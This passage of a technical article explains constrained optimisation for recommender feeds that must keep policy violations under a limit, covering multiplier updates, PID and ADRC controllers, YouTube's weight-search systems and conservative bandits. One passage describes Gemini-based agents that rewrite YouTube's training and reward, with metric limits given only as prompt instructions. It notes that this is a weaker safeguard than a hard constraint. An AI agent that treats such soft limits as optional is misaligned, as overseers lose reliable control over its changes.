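But engagement does change, and then the two methods give different results. Suppose again that an operator raises all engagement weights by 42%. The penalty at which plain and edgy items tie rises from 2.5 to 3.55, so with a fixed penalty of 2.6, edgy items now win permanently. The multiplier is also too low at first, but with η = 1 it reaches 3.55 after about 53 rounds of edgy items, which add 1.05 to the total excess over the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that multiplying all rewards by some factor multiplies the correct λ by the same factor. The step size has to grow with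 it, or the controller responds slowly. They suggest rescaling the cost term by the ratio of the reward and cost gradients. With this correction, their learning curves hardly changed when they made rewards ten times larger or smaller.

The multiplier also handles the tie between plain and edgy items, which a fixed penalty cannot do in a ranker that always puts the highest score first. As λ moves back and forth across 2.5, the ranker alternates between the two kinds of item from round to round, although it cannot mix them within a round. This works only while the updates continue. If the operator freezes λ at the end of training, the system shows only edgy items at 2.49, or only plain items at 2.51. Freezing λ does less harm on a real platform, where the rate changes in small steps.

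Neither method can meet an impossible limit. When τ = 0.005, even plain items exceed it, so λ keeps rising and reaches about 52 after 10,000 rounds with η = 1. If the operator then relaxes the limit to 0.03, λ needs about 2,500 rounds of plain items to fall back to 2.5. Control engineers call this effect windup. A ceiling on λ prevents it, but turns the method back into a fixed penalty whenever λ reaches the ceiling. The operator can at least treat a λ that keeps rising as a warning that the limit is out of reach.

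### Zero duality gap

Swapping the order of play could in principle lose something. For each λ, let d(λ) be the largest value of L that any policy can reach. This is never below the best reward within the limit, P, since a policy that keeps the limit loses nothing from the penalty term. The dual problem looks for the λ with the smallest d(λ), and the duality gap is the difference between that minimum and P. In the example,

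d(λ) = max(0.50 + 0.02λ, 0.60 − 0.02λ, 0.80 − 0.47λ),

which has its minimum of 0.55 at λ = 2.5. The gap is zero. If policies could not randomise, the best one within the limit would be the plain feed with its reward of 0.50, the dual minimum would still be 0.55, and the gap would be 0.05.

For a bandit, this is ordinary linear programming, because a policy is just a set of probabilities over items. A Markov decision process is less clear, because the total reward is not a concave function of the policy. Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is still zero if rewards and costs are bounded, at least one policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition), and the policy can assign any probabilities to actions in each state.

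Their proof replaces the policy with its occupation measure, the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair. Total reward and total cost are both linear in this measure. Any weighted average of two occupation measures is also the occupation measure of some policy, so if one policy reaches a reward R₁ at limit τ₁ and another reaches R₂ at τ₂, some policy achieves the weighted average of the rewards at the same weighted average of the limits. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the limit, as in the example, where the multiplier falls from 2.5 to 0.44 as the limit loosens. Together with Slater's condition, this concavity makes the duality gap zero.

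Real systems use a neural network or some other formula with finitely many parameters, which cannot represent every policy. If it can come within ε of any policy, in total difference of action probabilities in every state, then the loss is at most

(B₀ + λB)ε/(1 − γ),

where B₀ bounds the reward, B bounds the cost and λ is the multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. Take the example as a process with a single state, bounds of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99. An ε of 0.01 then gives a bound of 3.5 on the loss, against a best total reward of 55. Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks in use fall short of this condition, since they output only an average action and sometimes a variance. A ranker that sorts by score is narrower still, because it gives all the probability to one order.

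They also prove that the alternating method converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum if a learning algorithm nearly solves the penalised problem at each value of λ. A larger η gets there in fewer steps but widens the neighbourhood. The proof concerns the value of d(λ) and does not limit constraint violations before convergence. In their test, an agent had to cross a small grid by one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. When they solved the penalised problem exactly at each step, the gap vanished. With a single learning step per update, the gap shrank more slowly, and with a very coarse policy the agent failed to learn the task.

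*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) restates the theorem and infers that a constrained problem is no harder than an ordinary one, apart from the "relatively simple task" of finding the best multipliers. In the example, however, the right multiplier does not determine the policy, because at λ = 2.5 plain items, edgy items and every mixture of them score the same. The theorem also assumes that the transition probabilities are known. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a small problem in which a transition probability is known only to lie in a range and the policy must do well in the worst case. The duality gap in that problem is not zero unless the range shrinks to a point. A recommender that had to stay within its limit under any plausible user behaviour would face this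 version of the problem.

### Oscillation

The example assumed that the learner responds to each new λ at once and that costs are measured without delay. With a delay, the same update overshoots. If reviewers take fifty rounds to return a measurement, the system shows violating items for 51 rounds before λ moves. Measurements from those rounds keep arriving after the feed has changed, and they push λ up to about 24. The system then shows plain items for more than 1,100 rounds. After that, λ swings between roughly 1.5 and 3.5, and the feed alternates between about a hundred rounds of edgy items and a hundred of plain ones. The average still approaches 3%, but users see a feed at 5% for long stretches.

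Stooke and colleagues explain such swings with control theory. The multiplier is η times the accumulated excess, which makes it an integral controller, one that responds only to accumulated error. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks when the cost has come back down to the limit, a quarter of a cycle after the cost peaked. The policy then keeps getting more cautious although it already complies, and it is still getting less cautious when the cost next rises past the limit. A slow learner makes this worse. The usual convergence proofs nevertheless require λ to change more slowly than the policy, so the cost may stay above the limit for many rounds before the penalty takes full effect.

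Their remedy is to use all three terms of a PID controller, a standard device in industry whose letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. With e for the current excess, I for the accumulated excess and Δc for the increase in cost since the last measurement (zero if it fell), the rule is

λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I I + K_D Δc).

Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary update. The proportional term reacts to the present excess without waiting for it to accumulate, and the derivative term raises the penalty while the cost is still approaching the limit. Once the cost has settled at the limit, both terms are zero and λ equals K_I I. The accumulated excess therefore still ends at λ/K_I, unless I has hit zero along the way. PID control can remove the swings around the limit, but not the net excess needed to build up λ.

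Stooke and colleagues tested the rule in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves toward goals or buttons and incurs a cost when it touches a hazard. The ordinary update overshot or oscillated in most of the tasks. Raising its step size reduced and eventually removed the swings, but λ then jumped between extremes, which lowered the robots' reward. Adding the proportional term damped the swings at moderate step sizes and kept the reward high. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, the derivative term also prevented the initial overshoot.

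But *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a rival method, reports no significant difference between PID and the ordinary update, even after considerable tuning. On the Car Goal task, the mean safety cost during training was 13.7 with PID, 16.7 with the ordinary update and 19.9 with no constraint. In the worst 1% of cases, the cost was higher with PID, at 83 or more against 64 with the ordinary update.

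### The ADRC method of 2026

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different controller, active disturbance rejection control, which adds two things to PID. First, an observer estimates from recent changes in the cost how strongly everything other than λ is raising or lowering it, and the controller sets λ to counteract that effect. Second, the method replaces the limit at the start of training with a target that begins at the current cost and falls gradually to τ. This avoids a sudden jump in λ, though for a content policy it would mean tolerating a planned excess over the limit in the early rounds. In one test, the share of training episodes over the limit was 33% with the full method and 65% without the gradually falling target.

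The abstract claims reductions of up to 74% in violations, 89% in their size and 67% in average cost. These figures match a single comparison in the paper's tables, on RacecarGoal, where a simulated car drives to a goal past hazards. With one ADRC setting, 20.4% of episodes exceeded the limit, against 79.3% with PID. Over five random seeds on the same task, the figures were 47.1% and 72.3%, a reduction of about a third. Some other tasks show larger gains, but on RacecarButton, even the ordinary update had fewer violations than ADRC with two of the four learning algorithms.

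The safer behaviour sometimes reduced reward. On SafetyHopper, with a learning algorithm called TRPO, the violation rate fell from 39% under PID to 1%, while the reward fell by a quarter, from 1,448 to 1,081. The average cost halved, from 24.4 to 12.0, so part of the drop in violations came from keeping the cost far below the limit. An operator could get some of the same effect with any of these methods by setting a lower τ.

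All of these tests limited contact with hazards or similar quantities in simulated robots. The results may carry over only in part to recommenders, because the two respond to λ at different speeds. Girstl and colleagues point out that a learner trained directly on r − λc adapts slowly when λ changes much, because it has to relearn its whole value function. One that predicts reward and cost separately can combine them with the current λ when it chooses. Many recommenders already predict engagement and violation separately, so a new λ can reorder the very next feed. Their delays are more likely to come from measurement, as in the fifty-round example, and a proportional or derivative term that acts on old measurements also responds late.

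### Augmented Lagrangians and the final policy

Even without delays, the guarantee for alternating methods usually covers a mixture of all the policies from the run, but an operator wants to deploy a single policy. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe this mismatch in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. To use the mixture, a system has to store every past policy and draw one at random, which may break the limit badly. Over the first 1,000 rounds of the example with η = 1, the mixture has a violation rate of about 3.25%, but one draw in a thousand gives the policy from round 1, which has a violation rate of 50%. Practitioners therefore deploy the last policy, which the guarantee does not cover.

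An augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty on the square of the excess. When the limit is in play, the policy maximises

E[r] − λ(E[c] − τ) − (β/2)(E[c] − τ)²,

with β as the strength of the new term. Its effect is to raise the price as the excess grows, to λ + β(E[c] − τ). This breaks the tie in the example. At λ = 2.5 a feed of only edgy items now faces a price above 2.5 and a feed of only plain items faces one below it, so the half-and-half mixture is the unique best policy.

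Lu and colleagues update λ with a step of β/2. With β = 250 and λ = 0, three quarters of the items shown by the best policy are edgy, and the violation rate is 4%. The update raises λ to 1.25, the next policy has a rate of 3.5%, and the excess halves each time. The learner never goes through a phase of violating items, and the total excess is 0.02, again λ divided by the step. But in each round the learner must solve a complete optimisation problem over policies that can randomise. A penalty on the squared average also cannot become a fixed deduction for each item, because the right deduction depends on the rest of the feed.

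Lu and colleagues prove that their method's last policy comes within ε of the best reward and of meeting the limit after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². The method needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations in total, so halving the error can take 64 times as many. The proof covers policies stored as tables and a simple parametric family, but not neural networks. On a small grid with a cliff, the method converged smoothly where an ordinary alternating method oscillated. On simulated robots, it performed about as well as established methods.

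A single multiplier also controls only an average. A platform-wide rate of 3% could mean 30% for a tenth of the users and none for the rest, a concentration that personalised ranking can easily produce. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network to output a separate multiplier for each state, which in a feed could mean each user's situation. The ordinary update oscillates more in such a network, because a multiplier that overshoots in one state also raises the multipliers of similar states. To stabilise it, they use the same kind of squared penalty and train the network toward a calculated target for each state's multiplier.

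## How YouTube sets ranking weights automatically to hold secondary metrics

A multiplier reaches the right penalty only after the recommender has exceeded the limit for a while. Google engineers have described two systems, both launched on YouTube, that instead use recorded data to search for the right weights before most users see the resulting feed. Each system has one primary objective, long-term user satisfaction, and several secondary objectives that should not fall below a floor. Neither paper identifies any secondary objective as a measure of policy violations. The results show how well a very large recommender can hold some metric steady, and applying them to content policy is an extrapolation.

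### The Learned Ranking Function

The Learned Ranking Function of Wu and colleagues replaced a hand-designed formula whose weights YouTube had tuned by trial. It went live first on the page where people watch a video, then on the home page and in Shorts. Its stated problem is to

maximise J₁(π) subject to J_k(π) ≥ β_k for k = 2, …, m,

where J₁ is the discounted total of user satisfaction under policy π and each other J is the total of a secondary reward. A limit on violations fits this form if the secondary reward is minus the cost.

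The ranking formula comes from a simple model of how someone reads a list. At each item the user clicks with probability p, leaves the page with probability a, or moves on to the next item. The lift L of a video is the future reward if the user clicks on it, minus the future reward if the user leaves without clicking. (Leaving has some value, since people come back to YouTube through other pages.) With a single objective, the best order sorts videos by

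p/(p + a) × L.

To see why, take two neighbouring videos, A and B. With A first, they contribute p_A L_A + (1 − p_A − a_A) p_B L_B. With B first, they contribute p_B L_B + (1 − p_B − a_B) p_A L_A. The chance of reaching the videos below them is the same in either order, so A should go first when the first sum is larger. This condition simplifies to p_A L_A/(p_A + a_A) > p_B L_B/(p_B + a_B).

With several objectives, the system estimates a separate lift for each and replaces L with

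L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_mL_m.

If L₂ is the lift in the negative of the cost, w₂ serves the same function as λ. The first version launched with fixed weights. The engineers often had to search for new weights after adding a feature or changing the model's architecture, so they made the search part of training.

The system cannot observe J for weights it has never used, so it relies on a substitute. Users' responses to the random candidates that it promotes for exploration depend less on the current ranking than ordinary logs do. On this data the system solves

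minimise E[(w₂L₂)² + … + (w_mL_m)²]
subject to corr(r_k, L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_mL_m) ≥ α_k for k = 2, …, m,

where r_k is the secondary reward that followed from showing the random candidate. The constraint actually imposed is therefore a floor on a correlation: videos that bring more of the secondary reward should tend to get higher combined lifts. The quantity to minimise keeps the ranking close to the one that satisfaction alone would produce. With one secondary objective, w₂ is either zero or the solution of a quadratic equation. With more, the engineers apply the constraints one after another.

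Wu and colleagues give no formula linking the correlation floor α to the original floor β, and they tune reward parameters of this kind in live experiments. In the evaluation data, the reward is zero when the user does not click. If cost were recorded the same way, a violating video that a user saw in the list but did not open would add no cost.

The main evidence for the method is a single comparison. A change to the model's architecture moved a secondary objective by 13.15% before the constraint went live and by 1.46% afterwards, a shift Wu and colleagues consider small for that metric. They do not name the objective or give a confidence interval. They report gains in satisfaction from two other launches, 0.21% for the first version of the system and 0.66% for the model of clicking and leaving. They give no such figure for the constraint, so its effect on engagement is unknown.

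### Automated Constraint Targeting

Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, describe a successor in spirit, Automated Constraint Targeting, which adds adjustable weights to an existing ranking formula and measures the secondary metrics more directly. They call the floors "guardrails". The problem is to

minimise w₁² + … + w_n² subject to S_i(w) ≥ ε_i for i = 1, …, n,

where S_i(w) is the value of secondary metric i when the system ranks with weights w, and ε_i is its guardrail. Zero weights leave the original scores alone. A metric that already meets its guardrail therefore gets a weight of zero, just as a multiplier is zero when the limit has no effect.

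YouTube starts by picking two candidates at random for a small fraction of requests and showing both in prominent positions. Beutel, Chen and colleagues introduced this technique in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (2019). They put the pair in second and third place, in random order, so that neither item got more clicks because the ranker had given it a better position. Showing one random pair disturbs users much less than shuffling the whole list. The engineers then attach the predictions of every model under test to each pair, so they can use one set of pairs for many experiments.

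The next step is to evaluate candidate weights offline. For given weights, the item with the higher score wins its pair, and the estimate of the metric is the average over all winners:

Ŝ_i(w) = average of s_i(winner),

where s_i is the metric's value for one item, for instance 1 if the user liked the video and 0 if not. Trying new weights requires only a new set of winners, with no live experiment.

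A grid search then tries many weights, discards those for which any estimate falls below its guardrail, and keeps the smallest that remain. With four metrics and 100 candidate values for each weight, a full search has to try 100 million combinations. Searching in two groups of two cuts this to 20,000, and searching one weight at a time, as YouTube does, cuts it to 400. Searching one at a time is safe only if tuning the weight for one metric hardly affects the others, because the published algorithm makes a single pass and does not recheck earlier guardrails. Chang and colleagues justify this choice with the low correlations between their metrics and a test in which they reversed the order of two metrics and got the same weight for the first. A violation penalty might be less independent of other guardrails, such as one on the share of news. The algorithm also has no rule for when no weights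 on the grid meet the guardrails.

Finally, the system exports one formula for the production model and one for each experimental model. It repeats the whole process on a schedule, for example daily. Each run can set a weight directly to the value implied by the latest pairs, whereas a multiplier has to build up excess violations before it raises the weight.

### Results on two metrics

Chang and colleagues tested the method on two secondary metrics. They describe the first only as "a video property", and the second governs how the system ranks different formats. For each metric, they made a change to the production model that they knew would lower it, then ran live experiments comparing a fixed, hand-set weight with one set automatically. The figures are changes relative to production, with 95% confidence intervals.

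| Metric | Fixed weight | Automatic weight |
|---|---|---|
| Video property | −13.40% (−13.44 to −13.35) | −2.25% (−2.32 to −2.18) |
| Ranking of formats | +0.39% (+0.34 to +0.44) | +0.03% (−0.06 to +0.11) |

The method removed about five sixths of the drop in the first metric but did not fully restore this guardrail. The remaining 2.25% drop is well outside the margin of error and nearly three times the 0.8% change that, according to Chang and colleagues, a routine retraining of the production model typically causes.

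In the second result, the metric rose slightly with a fixed weight, although the altered model was supposed to lower it, and the paper does not explain why. The sign or the label may be wrong. If the rise is real, the method may have brought the metric back down because it picks the smallest weight that satisfies the floor, and that weight could be smaller than the hand-set one. In that case, the test shows that the method can hold a metric steady, but not that it can stop this metric from falling.

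### What the offline measures can miss

Both systems constrain quantities they can calculate offline rather than the feed's violation rate. The invented example with three types of item shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose random candidates come equally from the three types and the system ranks by r − λp. The second column gives the correlation between an item's score and whether it keeps the rules, which is a simplified version of the Learned Ranking Function's constraint that ignores clicks. The third column gives the violation rate among the winners of random pairs.

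| λ | Correlation | Violation rate, pair winners | Violation rate, top of feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.55 | 29.6% | 50% |
| 0.5 | −0.16 | 19.6% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 8.7% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.57 | 7.8% | 1% |

Between λ = 0.5 and λ = 1 the correlation rises steeply, although the top of the feed stays the same. Between 1 and 3 the correlation hardly changes, while the violation rate at the top falls by four fifths. The pair measure's estimate cannot fall below 7.8%, because one pair in nine consists of two violating-type items and one of them has to win. No weights would therefore meet a guardrail set at the 3% limit. Someone has to use live tests to find which offline level corresponds to 3% in the feed, and check again when the mix of candidates changes.

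Chang and colleagues checked their estimate against live results for the first metric. Across 100 past A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system on randomly chosen groups of users, the offline estimate and the observed online change had a correlation of 0.82, so a straight-line fit would account for about two thirds of the variation in the online changes. But the correlation does not show whether the estimates were the right size, because it would still be 0.82 if every offline estimate were halved. An error of that kind could have left part of the 13.40% drop uncorrected.

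Rare content makes the measurement harder. Beutel and colleagues used random pairs to study a group that made up about 0.2% of items. When a pair contained one item from the group and one from outside it, the production model was 35.6% better, in relative terms, at recognising which item the user would click if that item came from outside the group. They added a term to the training objective that cut the gap to 2.6%, and overall engagement stayed neutral in most live tests. To have enough data for that term, they had to rebalance the pairs so that about half of the clicked items came from the small group.

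Violating videos may be just as rare. If they are 0.2% of candidates and the ranking ignores violations, 10,000 random pairs will produce about 20 violating winners, with a standard error of more than a fifth of that number. In a daily search, this much noise could move the weights more than any real change does. Reducing the standard error to 0.8% of the count, the size of a routine retraining movement, would take nearly eight million pairs. Unlike likes, violations do not depend on how the user reacts, so a platform could score millions of candidate pairs from its logs without showing them. This would also keep random violating videos out of prominent positions.

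### Why unrelated changes cause drift

The 13% movements matter because the changes behind them may be unrelated to content rules. For instance, a new architecture may spread its satisfaction predictions more widely, which makes a fixed penalty relatively smaller. If the metric were a violation rate at the 3% limit, a 13.4% rise would bring it to 3.40%, and a 2.25% rise would bring it to 3.07%. A single rise to 3.07% is tolerable, but if each new model's guardrail were set at the previous model's level, ten such rises would bring the rate to about 3.75%. A guardrail fixed at an absolute level would prevent this, but Chang and colleagues do not describe how YouTube sets the levels.

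Engineers can also cause drift through their choice of which models to launch. If a team tests many models and launches those with the highest satisfaction, and some of those gain satisfaction by showing more violating content, the team's choices push the feed toward that content even if no learning algorithm does. Chang and colleagues note more generally that a shift in a secondary metric can make it hard to tell whether a gain in the primary metric is genuine. Requiring every experimental model to meet the same guardrails removes much of the advantage a model gets from showing violating content.

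Automatic weights do not help if they are set only to raise engagement. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at the social media company ShareChat that also learns ranking weights from randomised traffic. The system randomises the weights themselves and gives more importance to results from weights that the new policy would be likely to choose. It then maximises a cautious estimate of one overall reward, such as long-term retention or growth, with no floors on secondary metrics. Such a system would keep a penalty on violations only to the extent that the penalty increased that reward.

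YouTube has most of what a violation guardrail would need. It explained in its 2021 post that trained evaluators rate videos for inaccuracy, intolerance and potential harm, and that classifiers extend these judgements to every video on the site. This gives each one a value, and the company's 0.5% goal for borderline views is the right kind of limit. But the post does not mention either ranking system. The closest link in the papers is the introduction to *ACT*, which lists "responsibility" with satisfaction and novelty as typical objectives. Chang and colleagues also do not report how much the guardrails reduce satisfaction, the primary metric.

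### Language models that propose the changes

Unrelated changes are becoming more frequent. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same Google team, describes agents that use the Gemini language model to rewrite YouTube's training algorithm, model architecture and reward. One agent proposes changes and tests them offline, and another chooses which to try on live traffic. The agents run on the order of a hundred experiments a week, compared with about one to ten under the manual process.

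The formal problem has a constraint, but the example given is training cost. Limits on user metrics appear in the instructions to the second agent, such as "Keep Metric#3 ≤ +1%". A language model may follow this line while ranking candidates, but that is a weaker safeguard than a search that rejects every set of weights that puts a metric below its floor. Human engineers still review the metrics at the end. Wang and colleagues report gains in two top-level metrics but no results for the guardrail metrics. They cite the Learned Ranking Function but not Automated Constraint Targeting, so it is unclear whether the newer method corrects the weights of the agents' models.

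In one launch, an agent added a reward factor for whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site, which raised the metric for that part of YouTube by 0.17%. Such a change alters the primary objective, so engineers would need to reweight any violation penalty they had matched to the old reward.

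## Conservative bandits: guarantees relative to the existing policy

YouTube's search tests its weights offline before it releases them. A bandit learner explores on live traffic instead, and it tends to do worst in the early rounds, when it has the least data. Conservative bandits limit those early losses by comparing the learner with the baseline policy, the ranking policy already in use. If bₛ is the item that the baseline would have shown in round s, the learner has to satisfy

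r(a₁) + … + r(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α)[r(b₁) + … + r(bₜ)] for every round t,

where r is the expected reward and α is the fraction of the baseline's reward that the operator is prepared to lose. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, introduced the problem with a fictional company that wants to experiment with its landing page but cannot afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any time. For this company, α is 0.1. The condition constrains only reward and contains no measure of rule-breaking.

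### Building up room to explore

The difference between the two sides of the condition is the learner's budget. In each round, Conservative UCB, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, takes three steps:

1. It computes an upper and a lower confidence bound for the reward of each arm and picks the arm with the highest upper bound, as an ordinary upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm would.
2. It calculates the budget that would remain after showing this arm. For this it counts every choice other than the baseline, past and present, at its lower bound.
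3. If the result is zero or more, it shows the arm. Otherwise it shows the baseline's item, which adds α times the baseline's reward to the budget.

In the invented example, let plain items be the baseline and let α = 0.1. The learner must then average at least 0.45 per showing. Each plain item earns 0.50 and adds 0.05 to the budget, while an untested item might earn nothing and use up 0.45. The learner therefore shows nine plain items before its first experiment. As data come in, the lower bounds rise for both past and present rounds, so experiments become more frequent. The condition holds in every round with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the risk the operator accepts that some confidence interval is wrong.

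### The price of caution

Regret here is the loss relative to the arm with the highest reward. That arm always meets the condition because its reward is at least as high as the baseline's.

A simpler method, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, shows only the baseline until the budget covers everything that an ordinary algorithm might lose, and then explores freely. If the possible loss is R and the baseline earns r_b per round, the wait lasts R/(αr_b) rounds. In the example this is 20R, so covering a possible loss of 500 clicks takes 10,000 rounds. BudgetFirst multiplies the regret by a factor of order 1/(αr_b), whereas Conservative UCB only adds to it. Over T rounds with K alternatives to the baseline, its regret is at most of order

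√(KTL) + KL/(αr_b),

where L grows with the logarithm of T. The left-hand term is the regret of ordinary UCB, and the other is the price of caution. In the worst case no algorithm can avoid a price of order K/(αr_b), even if it has to meet the condition only in the last round. If rewards can change arbitrarily over time, the price in the proven bound rises to KL²/(αr_b)².

These formulas describe growth over long periods and are of little use for small experiments. For the example with δ = 0.05 and T = 10,000, the caution term in the paper's more detailed bound is about 18,800, although a system that always used the plain baseline would lose only 3,000. In simulations, however, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as ordinary UCB, with a baseline reward of 0.5, one better arm at 0.6, three worse arms at 0.4 and α = 0.1. Having to learn the baseline's reward along the way made little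 difference.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to contextual bandits whose expected reward is a weighted sum of d features. Its algorithm, CLUCB, keeps a set of plausible weights and checks the condition for the worst weights in the set. CLUCB's regret is that of the ordinary linear algorithm, of order d√T log T, plus its losses in rounds when it falls back on the baseline. The number of these rounds provably stays below a constant, however long the learner runs.

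That constant can be large. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) reports that such algorithms often show the baseline for a very long time before they explore. In its simulations, a version of Conservative UCB that checked the condition using the true rewards had almost the same regret as unconstrained UCB. Most of the added regret therefore comes from loose lower bounds, not from the condition itself.

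Garcelon and colleagues' own algorithm, CLUCB2, adds up the rewards that the learner actually received and subtracts a margin for random variation. After n rounds away from the baseline, this margin is of order √n, while the margin based on estimated feature weights is of order √(dn), where d is the number of features. With 100 features, the CLUCB2 margin is about a tenth as large, apart from constants and logarithms. When the most promising action fails the check, CLUCB2 also looks for the most promising action that passes, instead of immediately returning to the baseline. The proven regret bound has the same order as before, but CLUCB2 did better than earlier algorithms on synthetic and real data. Garcelon and colleagues also relaxed the condition so that it has to hold only at checkpoints, such as every few days. The extra regret from the constraint falls as the checkpoints become rarer.

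### Checks on every round and on whole rankers

Under a cumulative condition, high rewards in some rounds can offset low rewards in others. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) instead requires r(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α)r(bₜ) in every round. Its main algorithm, SCLTS, uses Thompson sampling but chooses only among actions that meet this condition for every plausible set of weights. If there are none, or if it has too little data, it falls back to the baseline action with a small random change, so that it still learns. This reduces the number of fallback rounds to order log T, from order √T in earlier work by Khezeli and Bitar. The bound on that number contains 1/α⁴, so halving α multiplies it by sixteen. In a simulation with a baseline reward of 0.5 and α = 0.2, the reward in early fallback rounds was about 0.475, and no round fell below the required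 0.4. The random change requires a continuous range of actions, which a feed that picks from a list of existing videos does not have.

Platforms usually replace a ranking model as a whole, and Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, apply the comparison at that level. Their Safe Exploration Algorithm trains a new ranker on data from the deployed one. It estimates what the new ranker would have earned by weighting each logged reward by

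(probability that the new ranker makes the logged choice)/(probability that the deployed ranker made it).

The new ranker goes live only when the lower confidence bound on its reward is at least as high as the upper bound for the deployed one. At any given check, the algorithm avoids deploying a worse ranker with probability at least 1 − 2δ. This bound was 90% in the experiments, and the algorithm never deployed a worse ranker in any of them. Unlike CLUCB, it also works with neural networks.

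The algorithm's caution reduced its gains most in the early rounds. In a ten-class classification task with noiseless rewards, it had earned 1,721 more than the baseline after 10,000 rounds, against 2,833 for unconstrained Thompson sampling, a shortfall of 39%. After a million rounds, the shortfall was 4%. When simulated clicks on ranked documents were almost random, the algorithm stayed with the baseline on all three datasets. This caution was justified on one dataset, where an unconstrained learner fell below the baseline, but on the other two, unconstrained learners improved on the baseline without harm. A variant that compared simple averages, without confidence bounds, never fell below the baseline in testing and often earned more.

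| Method | What has to meet the condition | Regret from learning | Extra regret from caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative UCB | Total reward up to each round | √(KT log T) | K log T/(αr_b) |
| CLUCB, CLUCB2 | Total reward up to each round | d√T log T | Constant as T grows |
| SCLTS | Reward of each round | √T (log T)^1.5 for fixed d | log T |
| Safe Exploration Algorithm | Estimated reward of each new ranker | No bound | No bound |

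### Why the reward condition permits drift

Violating items in the example earn 0.80 per showing, above the floor of 0.45. The learner avoids them at first only because their reward is still uncertain. With the simplest confidence interval of Wu and colleagues and δ = 0.05, the lower bound on that reward passes 0.45 after about 350 showings. From then on, the algorithm can show violating items without drawing on its budget. Each showing adds an expected 0.35 to the budget, seven times as much as a plain item, so violating items count as the safest by this measure.

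The regret bound guarantees that the violation rate approaches 50% in the long run. Regret grows more slowly than T and the best arm is the violating type, so the share of all other items must shrink to zero. The condition delays this drift while the learner collects data but does not limit how far it eventually goes.

Checking each round separately makes no difference, because a violating item passes that check too. Moradipari and colleagues suggest their method for avoiding recommendations that users extremely dislike, but people may enjoy a video that breaks the rules. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), in which many learners share one choice, and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) still place the condition on reward. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) replaces the fraction α with an allowance that grows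 with the logarithm of time, but the allowance still applies to the learner's ordinary loss.

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) adapts the condition to comparisons, in which a user sees two items and prefers one. Comparisons reveal only differences in appeal, so CLUCB's estimates can remain too uncertain to pass its check, and its regret can grow in proportion to T. The new method scores each item by its probability of beating the best one available and counts only the better item of each pair. Any pair that includes the baseline's item therefore passes, and the algorithm chooses the other item from the promising ones to make the comparison as informative as possible. In simulations, the method met its condition in every round, while unconstrained versions broke it early in nearly all settings. Counting only the better item would create a loophole in a content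 policy, however, because a violating item could be shown alongside the baseline's item in every round where the algorithm falls back on the baseline.

### Putting the condition on the cost

The repair is to keep the comparison with the baseline but apply it to the cost c:

c(a₁) + … + c(aₜ) ≤ (1 + α)[c(b₁) + … + c(bₜ)] for every round t.

The sign has changed because cost should stay low. With plain items as the baseline and α = 0.1, the ceiling on the average violation rate is 1.1 × 0.01 = 0.011. If a share q of the feed consists of edgy items and the rest of plain ones, then

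0.01(1 − q) + 0.05q ≤ 0.011,

which gives q ≤ 0.025. The learner may show edgy items in 2.5% of slots. Violating items could take only about 0.2% of slots and would earn less in total, so a learner that knows the rewards has no reason to show them. Drift stops, but the average reward is 0.5025, only a twentieth of the way from the plain feed's 0.50 to the 0.55 that the operator's 3% limit would allow. To use that limit in full, the operator has to set α = 2, or 200% more violations than the baseline.

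Exploration also becomes much slower if the learner knows nothing about a new item's cost. Each plain item now adds only 0.001 to the allowance. A new item whose probability of violating the policy could be as high as 1 uses up 0.989, so the learner has to show 989 plain items before each new one, instead of nine. An integrity classifier shortens the wait by estimating an item's cost before anyone sees it, provided that the operator trusts the estimate.

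The Safe Exploration Algorithm would need a similar change. It would deploy a new ranker only if the upper bound on that ranker's violation rate is at most 1.1 times the lower bound on the current ranker's rate. If both rankers have a violation rate of 1%, confidence intervals of plus or minus two standard errors become narrow enough to meet this condition after about 175,000 reviewed showings from each ranker.

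Moradipari and colleagues study a constraint on a second signal. The learner observes a noisy value of that signal after each round and has to keep its expected value above 1 − α times the baseline's. They prove that the number of fallback rounds is again of order log T, but they assume that the best action does at least as well on the second signal as the baseline does. In the example, edgy and violating items both earn more than plain ones and break the rules more often, so the assumption fails. This conflict between reward and rules is the case that matters for content policy.

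### Facebook's test on video uploads

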